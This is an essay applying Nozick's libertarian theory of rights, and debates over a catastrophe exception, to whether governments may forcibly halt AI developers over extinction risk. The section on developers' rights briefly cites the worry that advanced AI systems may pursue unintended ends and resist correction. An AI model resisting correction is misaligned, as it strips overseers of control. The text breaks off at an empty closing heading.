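# Catastrophe exceptions to libertarian rights, and what they would permit against AI developers

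## Rights as limits on action in libertarian theory

Libertarianism is a family of political theories that give each person strong rights over their own body, labour and property, and that allow the state to do little more than protect those rights. Its best-known philosophical defender, Robert Nozick, argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that rights limit what anyone may do to a person, however much good would come from violating them. A catastrophe exception would permit someone to act against a person's right because respecting it would allow a catastrophe. Nozick left open whether any such exception exists, and his successors disagree. The question has become practical because some people who fear that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could wipe out humanity want governments to stop companies from building it, by force if necessary.

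### Claims, liberties and the minimal state

The word "right" can mean either a claim-right or a liberty-right, and this debate has to keep the two apart. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rights, A has a claim that B do something if and only if B has a duty to A to do it. An employee, for example, has a claim to her wages because her employer owes them to her. A liberty-right is only the absence of a duty. Two people who spot the same coin on the pavement are each at liberty to pick it up, and neither wrongs the other by getting there first.

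Most everyday rights combine a liberty with a claim that protects it. Eric Mack, a libertarian philosopher, gives the example of the right to scratch one's nose in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*. A person with this right has no duty to refrain from scratching, and everyone else has an enforceable duty not to interfere.

The basic rights in Nozick's theory are negative, meaning that they limit what others may do to a person but do not require others to help. A stranger may not push you into a river, but he has no enforceable duty to pull you out. People hold these rights before any law or social contract exists, and they can waive them, as a boxer does when he agrees to a match. A positive right, even a right to protection from murderers, must come from some special source, usually a contract. Without such a source, people endangered by a catastrophe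 have no right to have others give something up to save them, and an argument for coercion cannot rest on their need alone.

For Nozick, the state has no permissions that individuals lack. A police officer who breaks down a door therefore needs a justification that would also serve a private person in the same position. Nozick thought only a minimal state was legitimate, one that protects life, liberty, property and contract. It does not redistribute income, make people moral or stop them from harming themselves. On Mack's reading it does not even tax, and in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* he corrects the Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen for supposing otherwise. The minimal state may use force against killers, thieves and swindlers. It has no general power to forbid an activity because the country would be better off without it, though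 Nozick allowed it to prohibit some risky activities if it compensated the people it restrained.

### A limit on action or a goal to pursue

Consequentialism is the view that the right act is the available act with the best results. Utilitarianism, its most familiar version, measures results by people's happiness or wellbeing. Deontology is the view that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results. Nozick's rights are deontological. He called them side constraints, meaning limits on what one may do to others, whatever one's goal.

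Mack uses a case of killing to contrast rights as limits on action with rights as goals. W is about to kill three innocent people, and A can prevent this only by killing B, who is also innocent. If the right to life sets a goal, everyone should try to bring about as few killings as possible, so A should kill B to prevent three killings. Nozick called this view a "utilitarianism of rights" and rejected it.

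Suppose W will kill three people unless A kills B. If the right to life is a side constraint, A and W each have a duty not to kill. A may fight off W, who is the attacker, but may not kill B to stop him. If A leaves B alone and W kills the three, W breaches the duty three times and A does not breach it. Some philosophers find it odd that a rule against killing should forbid the act that leads to the fewest killings, and they call this the paradox of deontology.

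As Nozick stated the constraint, A's duty to B is the same whether W is about to kill three people or three million. Many readers who were happy to side with B against the three will hesitate at three million, as Nozick did in a footnote about "catastrophic moral horror".

### The argument from the separateness of persons

Nozick admitted that his book contains no precise theory of the moral basis of rights, but he did offer an argument. He and his Harvard colleague John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* had appeared in 1971, both objected to the way utilitarians impose losses on some people for the sake of larger gains to others. Nozick's argument starts from this objection and goes roughly as follows.

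1. It can be rational for a person to accept a cost now in order to avoid a greater cost to herself later, as when she agrees to a painful operation.
2. Utilitarians extend this reasoning to society. Some people should bear costs whenever others would gain more, because the overall social good would then be greater.
3. But society is not a further being that suffers the cost and enjoys the gain. There are only individual people, each with one life. Using one of them for the benefit of others uses him and benefits them, and that is all that happens.
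4. So gains to some people cannot morally outweigh a loss to another, in the way that a person's later gains can outweigh her own earlier loss.
5. To respect someone as a separate person, whose life is the only one he has, one must not impose sacrifices on him for other people's sake.
6. There are therefore side constraints: no one may sacrifice a person, or use him for others' ends, without his consent.

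Mack is sympathetic to the conclusion but thinks step 3 dismisses the utilitarian too easily. A utilitarian does not have to believe in a social being. She can hold that it is rational to reduce costs wherever they fall, and that prudence within one life is just the special case in which a single person bears all of them. To answer her, Nozick has to say that costs and benefits add up only within lives, and that this is what made the operation rational. Mack reads Nozick this way in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia: The Aftershock*, an essay for the book's fiftieth anniversary. On this reading, each life has its own separate importance, and there is no impersonal standard for weighing one person's ends against another's.

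Step 4 is a strong premise. If it is literally true, a billion deaths are a billion separate losses, and they do not add up to a single enormous loss that could be weighed against one person's right. Anyone who accepts the argument but also allows a catastrophe exception has to explain why numbers matter in extreme cases but not in others.

A second difficulty lies between steps 4 and 5. Nozick concluded that "there is no justified sacrifice of some of us for others". Mack points out that this could mean only that no sum of benefits to others requires a person to make a sacrifice, or justifies anyone in imposing one on her. It could also mean that whoever imposes the sacrifice wrongs her. Nozick plainly intended this stronger claim too, but he did not recognise that it was separate.

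Suppose that doctors could save five patients with blood from an unwilling passer-by. Step 4 implies that she has no duty to give it, and that the doctors cannot defend taking it by arguing that five lives add up to more than her interest in being left alone. It does not follow that they have a duty to leave her alone. Both sides may be at liberty to pursue their own ends, like the two people reaching for the coin, in which case the doctors need no defence. On this premise the passer-by has a liberty to refuse, but Nozick needs to show that she also has a claim against the doctors taking her blood.

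Step 5 is meant to establish a claim against being forced by appealing to respect. Mack finds Nozick's material on this point suggestive but not compelling. The argument has the same gap when applied to an AI company. Even if the company has no duty to shut down for the good of others, it does not yet follow that people who shut it down by force would wrong anyone.

Separateness also cannot be the whole basis of the constraints because, as Mack observes in his notes, most animals have separate lives too. Nozick added reason, free will, moral agency and other capacities that human beings usually have or are thought to have, along with the ability to guide one's life by an overall conception of how to live that one has chosen. A being with that ability can give its own life meaning, and Nozick suggested that this is what others must not override. His addition helps explain why persons have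 rights of this kind but does little to settle how strong those rights are.

The argument is weakest on how strong rights are. Vallentyne (2011), in *Nozick's Libertarian Theory of Justice*, agrees that people with separate lives have some rights protecting them, and that it is a mistake to care only about a social total. But he sees several ways to respect the separateness of people's lives. Rights might always be conclusive, be conclusive only under certain conditions, or have great weight but sometimes be outweighed. His example is a person who takes your gun without permission to protect ten innocent people from a murderer. One can think this permissible without treating you and the ten as parts of one organism.

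Richard Arneson (2011), in *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism*, makes a similar complaint about Nozick's whole chapter on constraints, which he says moves illicitly from "to some extent" to "entirely". Vallentyne and Arneson seem right at least that the separateness of persons is a good reason to deny that every gain in the total, however slight, justifies a sacrifice, but that it takes a further argument to show that nothing ever could.

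### Infringing a right and violating it

If some rights can give way, a neutral term for acting against a right is useful. Nozick's term "boundary crossing" covers acts that cross the limits set by a person's rights, whether or not the acts are permissible. Vallentyne distinguishes infringing a right from violating it. Someone infringes a right by crossing the boundary it protects without suitable authorisation, such as the holder's permission, and violates it if he also lacks a conclusive justification. Lightly striking a man without his permission infringes his right over his own body, but may not violate it if the blow is necessary and sufficient to save millions of lives.

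Even if such an emergency makes the blow permissible, the man may still have a right against it. In *The Realm of Rights*, Judith Jarvis Thomson (1990) made a similar point with the example of a father whose child falls seriously ill. The shortest route to the hospital crosses a corner of a neighbour's land, and the father may plainly take it. But if he has to ruin plantings from which the neighbour makes his living, he should ask first if there is time, and otherwise pay for at least some of the damage afterwards. Thomson argued that the simplest explanation is that the neighbour's claim to keep people off his land stood the whole time, and the father was nonetheless permitted to act against it. These duties would be harder to explain if the claim held only when people ought to stay off the land, because the neighbour would then have no claim in this case.

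Vallentyne agrees that someone who justifiably infringes a right typically still owes something, such as an apology or compensation.

A right is absolute if no consequence, however bad, can justify infringing it, so every infringement of an absolute right is a violation. Vallentyne reads Nozick as holding that rights are absolute, except possibly in cases of catastrophic moral horror. Defenders of a catastrophe exception think that infringing a right in such a case is not a violation, because the infringement is justified even though the right still stands.

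### The rights of AI developers

Existential risk from AI is the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of humanity's prospects, such as an irreversible collapse. People who take it seriously worry mainly about systems that outperform humans at most things, pursue ends that nobody intended and resist correction. Developers train such systems by running very large computations on specialised chips, and a government that stopped them would interfere with several of their rights. The first is property in chips and code. Nozick holds that the core of a property right in a thing is "the right to determine what shall be done with" it, so a rule against using chips for training infringes the owner's right even if he keeps the chips. The second is contract, since developers have made agreements with investors, chip suppliers, customers and staff. The third is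 freedom of inquiry, which needs no separate foundation in Nozick's scheme because researchers are at liberty to study whatever they like so long as they infringe nobody's claims, and their claims over their own bodies and equipment protect that liberty. The fourth is bodily liberty, since a researcher who keeps defying a ban backed by penalties will eventually be arrested.

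## Nozick's open question about catastrophic moral horror

A ban on training the most capable AI systems would infringe these rights. Whether it would also violate them depends on a question that Nozick raised in a footnote to *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* but hoped "largely to avoid". He asked whether side constraints are absolute or "may be violated in order to avoid catastrophic moral horror", and what a theory with such an exception would look like. Vallentyne would say "infringed" where Nozick wrote "violated".

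Commentators disagree even about which page the footnote is on. Mack gives page 29 in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, while Jared Warren gives page 30 in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State* (2026). Nozick himself gave page 30 when he looked back at the passage in a note in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981). Paul Boaheng quotes that note in his doctoral thesis, *Nozick’s Non-Libertarianism* (2007).

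Nozick's sentence combines three questions. The first is whether constraints are absolute, and deontologists across the political spectrum disagree about this. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2011), traditional Catholic moralists allow no exceptions to the rule against deliberately killing the innocent, while other deontologists think constraints can be overridden, especially when nothing else would avert a catastrophe.

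Anyone who denies that constraints are absolute then has to say what overrides them. Nozick mentioned only catastrophic moral horror, without defining it.

The remaining question is whether a constraint holds completely up to some point and then gives way, or weakens by degrees. Nozick hinted at the second possibility in a later passage on animals, where he asked whether one could save 10,000 of them from excruciating suffering by causing slight discomfort to a person who was not responsible for it. He suggested that the constraint may not seem absolute when one could prevent human suffering, and that perhaps it relaxes for animals too, though not as much.

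It is also unclear whether a catastrophe overrides a right or falls outside what the right covers. Boaheng imagines a billionaire who has hoarded food in a farming community where a long famine is killing people. The billionaire may keep his right to the food, like the neighbour in Thomson's example, and be owed something after people take it. Or his right may never have covered famines, in which case people who take the food do not infringe it.

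### Whether Nozick had a view

The plainest reading is that Nozick had not made up his mind. In the preface to *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, he told readers to expect open questions and unfinished arguments, and defended publishing a book in that state. Three years earlier, in an essay criticising the novelist Ayn Rand's moral argument, he had set aside the question of whether one may violate innocent people's rights to prevent monstrous deeds by others. He added that "perhaps avoiding great moral horror swamps people's rights", so that someone could be justified in doing what he knew would kill innocent people. In 1981 he described the book as having treated constraints as exceptionless, apart from one cautionary footnote about possible exceptions.

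Boaheng quotes all of these passages but takes the footnote as a tacit admission that rights are not absolute. He reasons that Nozick would have had no reason to raise the possibility if he had thought rights inviolable whatever the consequences. Boaheng also cites the passage on animals and a claim from Nozick's theory of property that if every water hole in a desert dries up except one, the owner of that one may not charge whatever he likes.

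The fact that Nozick raised the question is weak evidence that he accepted an exception. Philosophers often raise possibilities without accepting them, and Nozick did so more than most. The water hole is no better as evidence, because Nozick dealt with it through the Lockean proviso, a condition on acquiring property which requires, roughly, that an owner's holdings not leave others worse off. If the proviso limits what the owner holds, he has no right to charge what he likes in a drought, so his neighbours' thirst doesn't override any right of his. The passage on animals supports Boaheng more, since Nozick seems to lean towards an exception for people in agony, but he was still only trying the idea out.

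By 1981 Nozick had an answer to the first question. In *Philosophical Explanations* he wrote that no principle forbids every act with a given wrong-making feature, because another feature of the act can counterbalance that one. The political philosopher A. John Simmons saw this as softening Nozick's 1974 position. Boaheng replies that Nozick had already softened it in the 1974 book. Simmons's reading seems stronger, given how Nozick described that book in *Philosophical Explanations*.

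Leaving the question open weakened Nozick's argument. In *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism*, the 2011 chapter that charges Nozick with sliding from "to some extent" to "entirely", Arneson describes Nozick's strategy as an attempt to build on what most people already believe. Most people think that one may not do just anything to a person whenever the overall outcome would be better, and Nozick wanted to show that this belief is a reason to accept the much more controversial rights of libertarianism. Arneson calls the account of side constraints brilliant, but the common belief supports only a morality made up partly of side constraints, not one made up entirely of them.

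The footnote makes the gap clear. Someone unsure whether constraints survive a catastrophe is only partly sure of them, and needs an argument that nothing short of catastrophe could override them. Mack, who is far more sympathetic to Nozick than Arneson is, makes nearly the same complaint in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that Nozick does not explain why rights always defeat considerations of wellbeing, except perhaps in cases of moral horror. A libertarian blog post, Natural Rights Libertarian's *Arneson vs. Nozick on Libertarian Rights*, objects that Arneson wrongly treats self-ownership as the linchpin of the constraints. That may be a fair correction, since Mack finds no mention of self-ownership in Nozick's discussion of the state of nature, but it does not answer the charge of sliding.

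### Absolute, bounded absolute and restricted rights

Warren's distinction between three grades of right helps to show how much a libertarian would give up by allowing a catastrophe exception. If rights are absolute in his sense, it is wrong to cross a person's boundaries without their clear-headed and informed consent. Hardly anyone believes quite this. Few people would say, for example, that a doctor wrongs an unconscious stranger on a plane by treating him without consent.

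Warren therefore describes a second grade, bounded absolute rights, with three exceptions. Someone may cross a boundary without consent if consent is impossible to get, as on the plane, or if moral catastrophe is imminent. He may also do so to avoid a different boundary crossing, as when a man fleeing an axe murderer cuts across a corner of someone's land. Outside these cases the right is as strict as before. Restricted rights, the weakest grade, have further exceptions.

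Warren's example of a catastrophe is Professor Evil, who designs a machine that will destroy reality at the press of a button. Warren reports that natural-rights theorists disagree about whether to make exceptions for such cases. The example is not a very good test, though, because Professor Evil is himself the threat, and libertarians already allow defence against an aggressor. Warren writes in a note that it is fine to kill a mad scientist to save the world, but not to torture an innocent child to save it from Martian blackmailers. Only torturing the child would require a true catastrophe exception, and Warren rejects one in that case. AI developers fall somewhere between the scientist and the child, since they do not aim at disaster but are not bystanders either.

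Boaheng would object to calling the middle grade absolute. He argues that if a right counts as absolute whenever it holds outside catastrophes, nearly every political theorist is an absolutist. Rawls would qualify, and so would the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who called rights "trumps" but thought extraordinary harm to society could justify setting them aside. Boaheng is right that the label means little if the theorist may decide later what counts as a catastrophe.

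Still, the middle grade is useful. The Mises Institute's *Liberty versus “Relational Egalitarianism”* reports Arneson's simpler division between "hard" libertarianism, which treats rights as constraints that nobody may violate, and "soft" libertarianism, which accepts the same rights but not as absolute. That division puts a person who would infringe a right only to save the world in the same camp as one who would do so for a modest public benefit, even though the two would disagree about almost every actual law.

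Warren's main claim is that Nozick's own argument for the state depends on the weakest grade. Nozick imagined a society without a state, in which private agencies sell protection and one of them comes to dominate each region. The dominant agency forbids non-clients to use risky methods of enforcing their rights against its clients, and compensates those whom this disadvantages by offering them its services, at a reduced price if necessary. It then becomes a minimal state. But the non-clients never agreed to the prohibition, although the agency could have asked them, and no catastrophe is looming. Warren concludes that Nozick needed exceptions for risk and for compensation that bounded absolute rights do not include.

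To keep the agency from relying on his third exception, Warren has to hold that raising the chance of a boundary crossing is different in kind from starting one. Otherwise the exception might seem to cover the agency, which restrains outsiders to protect its clients from wrongful punishment, itself a boundary crossing. He says that an armed robber entering a house has started a boundary crossing, but a group of known robbers meeting for pizza has not. Nozick let the agency forbid even procedures it had too little information to judge reliable, and using such a procedure is very different from entering a house to rob it. So the claim about the weakest grade holds if Warren's distinction does. He admits that the distinction does not obviously permit prohibitions on drunk driving and dangerous science experiments, and training a powerful AI system looks more like a dangerous experiment than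 a burglary.

If Warren is right, the footnote matters less to Nozick's theory of the state than one would expect. A libertarian could allow a catastrophe exception and still think that every actual state is illegitimate, because states coerce people every day when no catastrophe is near. Likewise, Nozick's support for a minimal state is not evidence that he secretly accepted the exception.

### Nozick's later politics

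In *Robert Nozick, Libertarian?*, Boaheng and Cooper use the footnote to explain why Nozick kept calling himself a libertarian. His later books contain ideas that do not fit his 1974 theory, which allows the state only to enforce negative rights. Boaheng and Cooper explore the possibility that he had always accepted that one may infringe rights to avoid moral horror, in which case some of his apparent departures from the theory could be applications of that permission. However, they describe the footnote as acknowledging such a permission, whereas Nozick only asked whether there was one.

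Nozick departed furthest from his old libertarian position in *The Examined Life* (1989), where he wrote that it now seemed "seriously inadequate". He thought people could express their concern for one another through official public action, and that the government could tax even those who felt no such concern to pay for it. He suggested that citizens with moral objections to a policy might opt out of funding it but pay somewhat more, perhaps 5 per cent more, for other programmes. Warren recounts that Nozick also supported civil rights laws and some limits on freedom of speech and association. Nozick said he was only pointing to one major area where his old theory had gone wrong, not working out an alternative.

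It is hard to connect the footnote to any of this. Nozick's stated reason was that libertarians had looked only at the purpose of government and had neglected its symbolic meaning. He did not say that a horror would follow if people failed to express their concern together. Boaheng tries to connect the two through inheritance, which Nozick now wanted to tax, and suggests that the horror would be the prospect of ghastly poverty alongside immense wealth. But societies with large inheritances are ordinary, and if they count as moral catastrophes, then so does most of history. Boaheng's better point is that Nozick later arranged ethics in layers, with respect for rights at the bottom and responsiveness to others above it, and allowed small departures from respect for a large gain at a higher layer. This is one possible answer to the question about structure, although the gain need not be the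 avoidance of a catastrophe.

Warren offers a different explanation: Nozick never believed in strict rights, and the exceptions for risk and compensation that he had made to justify the state simply grew. His best evidence is Nozick's remark in *The Examined Life* that, when considering laws against discrimination, one need not decide whether people have a right to discriminate that is sometimes overridden or have no such right at all. Warren takes this as an admission that rights had stopped mattering. That is a strong conclusion to draw from one remark, but it does show how far Nozick had moved from the footnote, where it was still an important question whether a constraint could be overridden. The distinction would matter to an AI company whose data centre a government had closed, because it could decide whether the company is owed anything.

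Nozick himself played down the change. Mack notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that Nozick's introduction to *Socratic Puzzles* (1997) called his earlier remarks "reservations about some of the views" in his 1974 book. In *Invariances* (2001), he again held that a society should coercively demand only the ethics of respect, the layer of negative rights. In *An Interview with Robert Nozick*, Sanchez (2001) asked him why only that layer should be enforced. Nozick answered that it was the most important one, and that a society that tried to enforce more would infringe on it by interfering with people's voluntary choices. He also said that he had become a less "hardcore" libertarian but had never stopped calling himself a libertarian, and that rumours of his deviation "were much exaggerated".

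These statements bring Nozick closer to his earlier politics, but they leave open whether rights may be violated to avoid catastrophic moral horror. They concern what a society may enforce as a rule, and someone who thinks it should enforce only negative rights can also think it may infringe one of them to prevent a disaster. Nozick's most direct answer is still the 1981 passage about counterbalancing features, which implies that constraints can be overridden but sets no minimum on how much must be at stake.

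### What a moral horror might be

The phrase "moral horror" could refer only to terrible wrongs, so that genocide would count and an asteroid strike would not. Nozick's essay on Rand suggests this reading, since he was writing there about monstrous deeds by other people, and the word "moral" fits it. The exception would then resemble the utilitarianism of rights that Nozick rejected, applied only to the very worst violations. It would also, awkwardly, allow a doctor to infringe someone's right in order to stop a terrorist from releasing a plague, but not to stop an identical plague that had arisen naturally.

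The passage on animals suggests a broader reading, because excruciating suffering seems to loosen the constraint there, and Nozick did not ask whether anyone was to blame for it. Boaheng also reads "catastrophic moral horror" broadly, and would include famine, mass thirst and agony from any cause. He suspects that Nozick avoided the details on purpose. If Nozick had said which disasters count, he would have had to explain why others do not, and if being unable to look after oneself because of a disability counted, the minimal state would have to provide for people in that position. This is a guess about motive, but the difficulty is real, because a broad definition without a high threshold would permit most of the welfare state.

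Nozick did not say how many deaths would make a horror catastrophic, and any particular number would look arbitrary. Counting deaths is also hard to reconcile with his argument from the separateness of persons, on which deaths cannot be summed. His animal example, in which he weighed vast suffering against slight discomfort, suggests that the size of the imposition matters as well as the size of the disaster. In the essay on Rand he was willing to consider killing innocent people, which presumably only a much greater horror could justify.

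Human extinction would meet any threshold based on the number of deaths, but it might not count as a catastrophic moral horror if the term requires wrongdoing. If an AI system that was not a moral agent killed everyone, and nobody had intended it, the deaths would not be murders in the ordinary sense. A defender of the narrow reading would have to find the wrong in what the developers did, perhaps in recklessly exposing everyone else to the danger. On the broad reading, the deaths alone would be enough.

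## When stopping a developer is self-defence and needs no exception

A catastrophe exception matters only if the person being coerced still has the right that the coercion would violate. A householder who tackles an arsonist at her door does not have to show that a catastrophe is coming. The arsonist normally has a right not to be tackled, but he lost it, at least temporarily, when he struck the match. Even a libertarian who thinks rights are absolute can accept her defensive force, whether the fire threatens one person or a whole city.

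Suppose, though, that she can reach the arsonist only by smashing through a neighbour's greenhouse. The neighbour has threatened nobody and still has all his rights, so she needs a justification other than self-defence for breaking the glass and may have to pay for the damage. A government may stop AI developers without relying on any exception if they are like the arsonist, but it needs one if they are like the neighbour.

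The argument that they are like the arsonist goes as follows.

1. Anyone who exposes people to a serious risk of death without their consent crosses their boundaries.
2. Developers who train certain AI systems expose people to such a risk, and those people have not consented.
3. People may use necessary and proportionate force to stop others from crossing their boundaries, and a government may do so on their behalf.
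4. So a government may use necessary and proportionate force to stop those developers from training those systems.

Most libertarians accept the premise about force, although it is slightly too broad. In Thomson's example, a father drives across his neighbour's land to get a sick child to hospital. The neighbour presumably may not block the car, because the father is justified in crossing. A developer who claimed a similar justification on the ground that his system could cure cancer would be asking for an exception of his own, since he would be risking other people's lives without asking them for the sake of the system's benefits. Libertarians who refuse such exceptions to governments cannot easily grant one to a developer.

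### Whether imposing a risk crosses a boundary

Everyone imposes some risk of death on others. A woman who drives to the shops might kill a pedestrian, but hardly anyone thinks pedestrians may drag her out of the car to prevent it. The argument therefore has to cover only serious risks and define which risks are serious.

Nozick considered measuring risk by expected harm, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. An act would violate a person's rights if its expected harm to him reached some threshold. But in the natural-rights tradition even stealing a penny violates a right, so the threshold could not be higher than the harm of losing a penny. If a death counts as a loss of $10 million, a one-in-a-billion chance of death has an expected harm of one cent, so almost every car journey would violate somebody's rights. Nozick found no principled threshold, and he suspected that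 any point on a scale of probabilities would look arbitrary. He also suspected that a better theory would sort risky acts by some other feature, but he knew of no satisfactory theory that did.

Without a line, he compared three policies for risky acts: prohibit the act, permit it if the person who does it compensates anyone actually harmed, or permit it if they compensate everyone exposed to the risk, harmed or not. Extinction rules out the second policy, because nobody would be left to pay or be paid.

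Nozick also had more general reasons for not letting people cross boundaries and pay compensation afterwards. Money cannot make up for some injuries, and for others the person responsible could not afford the compensation. Some acts also frighten people even when they know they would be compensated for any injury. If a stranger tells a man, "I may break your arm next month, and I'll give you $2,000 if I do," the man will spend the month afraid. People who are never injured get nothing for their fear, and Nozick concluded that the public has a legitimate interest in forbidding such acts.

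This supports a prohibition on dangerous training, but not quite the claim that developers have lost their rights. Under Nozick's principle of compensation, people who prohibit a merely risky activity must compensate those whom the prohibition disadvantages, whereas the householder owes the arsonist nothing.

The anarchist economist Murray Rothbard (1977), in *Robert Nozick and the Immaculate Conception of the State*, thought that Nozick had conceded too much. Once people may use force against "risky" activities, he wrote, "the sky is the limit", because a government can justify any tyranny by pointing to somebody's fear. Nozick partly answers this in a footnote, where he says that the question of prohibiting an act arises only if the act crosses a boundary. A man therefore cannot have his neighbour's religion banned because it terrifies him. This does not settle the AI case, where the dispute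 is over whether imposing the risk crosses a boundary.

In *The Ethics of Liberty*, Rothbard required a threat to be "palpable, immediate, and direct" and embodied in an overt act. A training run whose dangers lie months ahead, and depend on what the finished system does, would probably not qualify. The libertarian philosopher Matt Zwolinski has understandably complained that the usual libertarian rule against aggression treats risk as all-or-nothing. Suppose a man holds a revolver with a thousand chambers and one bullet to a stranger's head and starts to pull the trigger. The stranger may surely fight back, although he would almost certainly survive. If a one-in-a-thousand chance of death is enough to justify self-defence here, Rothbard has to explain why a much higher chance would not be enough when a laboratory imposes it.

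Warren's explanation is that the right of self-defence applies only when someone starts a boundary crossing, not when they merely make one more likely. A victim can never be certain of an attack, since a robber's gun may be a toy, but Warren refuses to define aggression by a threshold of probability. The man with the revolver has begun an attack, though one unlikely to succeed, whereas a laboratory that raises everyone's chance of dying may not have attacked anybody.

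This works well for people who intend harm, and even for some who deny it. If a man stacks dynamite against your fence and lights a fuse, you need not believe him when he says he means no harm. But suppose he is building a nuclear reactor in his shed, sincerely confident in his design and willing to take much more risk than you are. He is not attacking you in any ordinary sense, but your right of self-defence is useless if you have to wait for the core to melt. Warren notes that later rights theorists, including Thomson, have more often accepted a right against exposure to risk. He regards this as a bigger departure from strict rights than Nozick's.

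The reactor case gives good reason to think some risks cross boundaries even when nobody intends harm. Rothbard is right that the line is vague and that governments will be tempted to move it, but these points don't show that there is no line. A libertarian who still prefers Warren's view cannot justify stopping most AI developers as self-defence, and would need a catastrophe exception.

### Developers who act in good faith

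Most AI developers do not want to hurt anyone. Many think their systems are safe, or that the world is safer if careful people build them first. Their good intentions affect how much force others may use against them, but on Nozick's account they do not rule out force.

His account has two variables. H is the harm that a person will do, and r is the degree of his responsibility for it, from 0 to 1. A defender may always inflict harm up to f(H), an amount that is at least as great as H and increases with it. If the attacker is responsible, he also deserves punishment equal to r × H, and the defender may use up some of that punishment in advance. The most that she may inflict is therefore

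f(H) + r × H.

For a psychotic attacker, r is 0 and the limit falls to f(H), which still permits deadly force against a deadly attack. The limit would likewise permit some force against an entirely blameless developer, though less than against one who knew that the project was reckless.

Nozick assumes that H equals the expected harm to the victim. If a system had a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone, H for any one person would be a hundredth of a death. Closing a data centre seems proportionate to that harm, but killing the engineers does not, unless the people at risk may add their risks together. A 1 per cent risk to 8 billion people is 80 million expected deaths. But a libertarian who relies on the separateness of persons denies that losses add up across lives, so he cannot easily use this total.

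The force must also be necessary. Nozick holds that the victim has a duty to retreat if repelling an attack would take more force than the formula allows. Nobody could retreat from an AI system capable of killing everyone, so it is unclear what his rule would require.

A developer has a stronger objection to being stopped if his system is safe than if he merely means well. If the system would never have hurt anyone, he was not a threat, and the people who stopped him made a mistake, though perhaps a reasonable one. Nozick thought people could sometimes act before they knew whether they were right. In his stateless society, a protection agency may stop a man from punishing one of its clients until it finds out whether the client wronged him, if the chance of a wrongful punishment is high enough. This reasoning supports a temporary halt for testing better than a permanent ban. Whether the chance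 of disaster from AI is high enough depends on estimates about which experts disagree widely. Even on the most pessimistic estimates, the argument applies only to the few companies that train the most capable systems.

### People who supply chips, power or money

A large training run depends on a chipmaker, a power company and investors, none of whom trains the model. Nozick discussed a related case in which many people each do something slightly risky, and the acts would frighten people together but not individually. He saw a case for prohibiting the combination, but thought it "unnecessarily stringent" to ban every act in it, since some could go ahead without ill effects. He added that nobody in a state of nature is entitled to decide which acts should go ahead.

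Suppliers differ from the people in this example because they contribute to one dangerous project instead of each adding a small danger of their own, so it matters what they know. A shopkeeper who sells a kitchen knife has no part in a later stabbing unless the customer said whom he meant to stab. A power company that keeps supplying a data centre after a fair inquiry has found the training there dangerous is more like the shopkeeper who was told, while a chipmaker that sells the same product to hospitals, film studios and AI companies is more like one who wasn't.

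Stopping a developer from receiving supplies is also different from restraining the supplier. The defence argument can justify police turning back a lorry full of chips at the gates of an AI company. The chipmaker loses a sale but can keep the chips, and it never had a right to have this customer continue a project that threatens others. The argument can't justify a government making the chipmaker get a licence for every sale, because that restrains a business that endangers nobody in most of its dealings.

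### Soares on risk as theft

In 2023, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of human extinction from AI, put a different argument to libertarians, about who pays for a risk. He begins with a factory whose lead dust endangers the neighbour's child. Many libertarians would let the owner carry on only if he pays for the damage. If the damage is severe, having to pay will give him a good reason to use another metal or contain the dust.

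Insurance can cover damage that the person responsible couldn't afford to pay for. Soares imagines a hundred people who each have a 1 per cent chance of causing damage worth ten times what they own. If they pool their money, they can pay when one of them causes the damage. Someone who takes such a risk uninsured keeps the profits if it goes well and leaves the losses to others if it goes badly. Soares calls this "theft with extra steps", and thinks that AI companies are doing it to everyone alive.

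Ordinary liability insurance would not help, because an insurer knows it would never have to pay out for the end of the world and so would sell that cover for almost nothing. So Soares says the company must pay each person in advance for the risk to their life, which is in effect the last of Nozick's three policies. If it cannot afford to, it must stop. He would prefer other businesses to enforce this by refusing to trade with companies that do not pay, but he doubts the world could organise that and therefore supports a shutdown enforced by states.

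The most concrete objection came from a reader who took a forecast of a 0.38 per cent chance that AI would wipe out humanity before 2100, and valued the world at twenty times its annual output. If annual output is about $100 trillion, the world is worth $2,000 trillion, and 0.38 per cent of that is $7.6 trillion. The companies would owe about $100 billion a year in equal payments over 77 years. The reader thought this was almost cheating, since by the same method anyone with a one-in-25-million chance of destroying the world would owe about $1 million a year.

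The result depends heavily on how one values the world. $100 billion a year is about $12 for each of 8 billion people, which is not much for a 0.38 per cent chance of death. The reader acknowledged leaving the value of human life out of his figure. If each life counts as $10 million, the risk comes to $38,000 per person and about $300 trillion in total, or nearly $4 trillion a year. No company could pay that, which is roughly what Soares expects.

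Another objection was that companies could promise to pay the premium out of their future success. Suppose a company had planned to keep 10 per cent of the universe and give the rest to humanity. It could raise humanity's share to 91 per cent and claim to have more than covered the premium, without reducing the danger. But if such promises do not count, requiring the premium might rule out a project with a 0.38 per cent chance of killing everyone and a 99 per cent chance of utopia. Soares accepts some borrowing against future gains, but admits it is unclear how much of the future the companies have any right to offer.

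Some people would not sell at any price. One reader said he would accept a 16 per cent chance of death for $1 million now, but would refuse any sum if he already had $50 million. The proposal is ambiguous about whether people may refuse the payment. If it is a trade, everyone has to agree, and a single refusal blocks the project. If actuaries set the price and people have to take it, the company is crossing their boundaries and paying afterwards for what they refused to sell. The libertarian legal scholar Randy Barnett, whom Warren quotes, argued against Nozick that a price makes an exchange permissible when the owner accepts it, but compensation does not make aggression permissible.

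The refusals help Soares with the defence argument, though, because they show that the companies do not have everyone's consent and probably could not buy it. The more serious difficulty is who would work out the risk. Actuaries have no past extinctions from which to calculate a premium, and an official with discretion to set one could make it high enough to end any unpopular activity. Soares replied that he was not offering a finished policy, only pointing out that risking what belongs to others without being able to cover the loss is an indirect, probabilistic form of theft. That seems right if imposing a risk already wrongs people. A follower of Rothbard would deny that it does, so the argument still needs the premise that serious risks cross boundaries.

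### Hanson on liability for near misses

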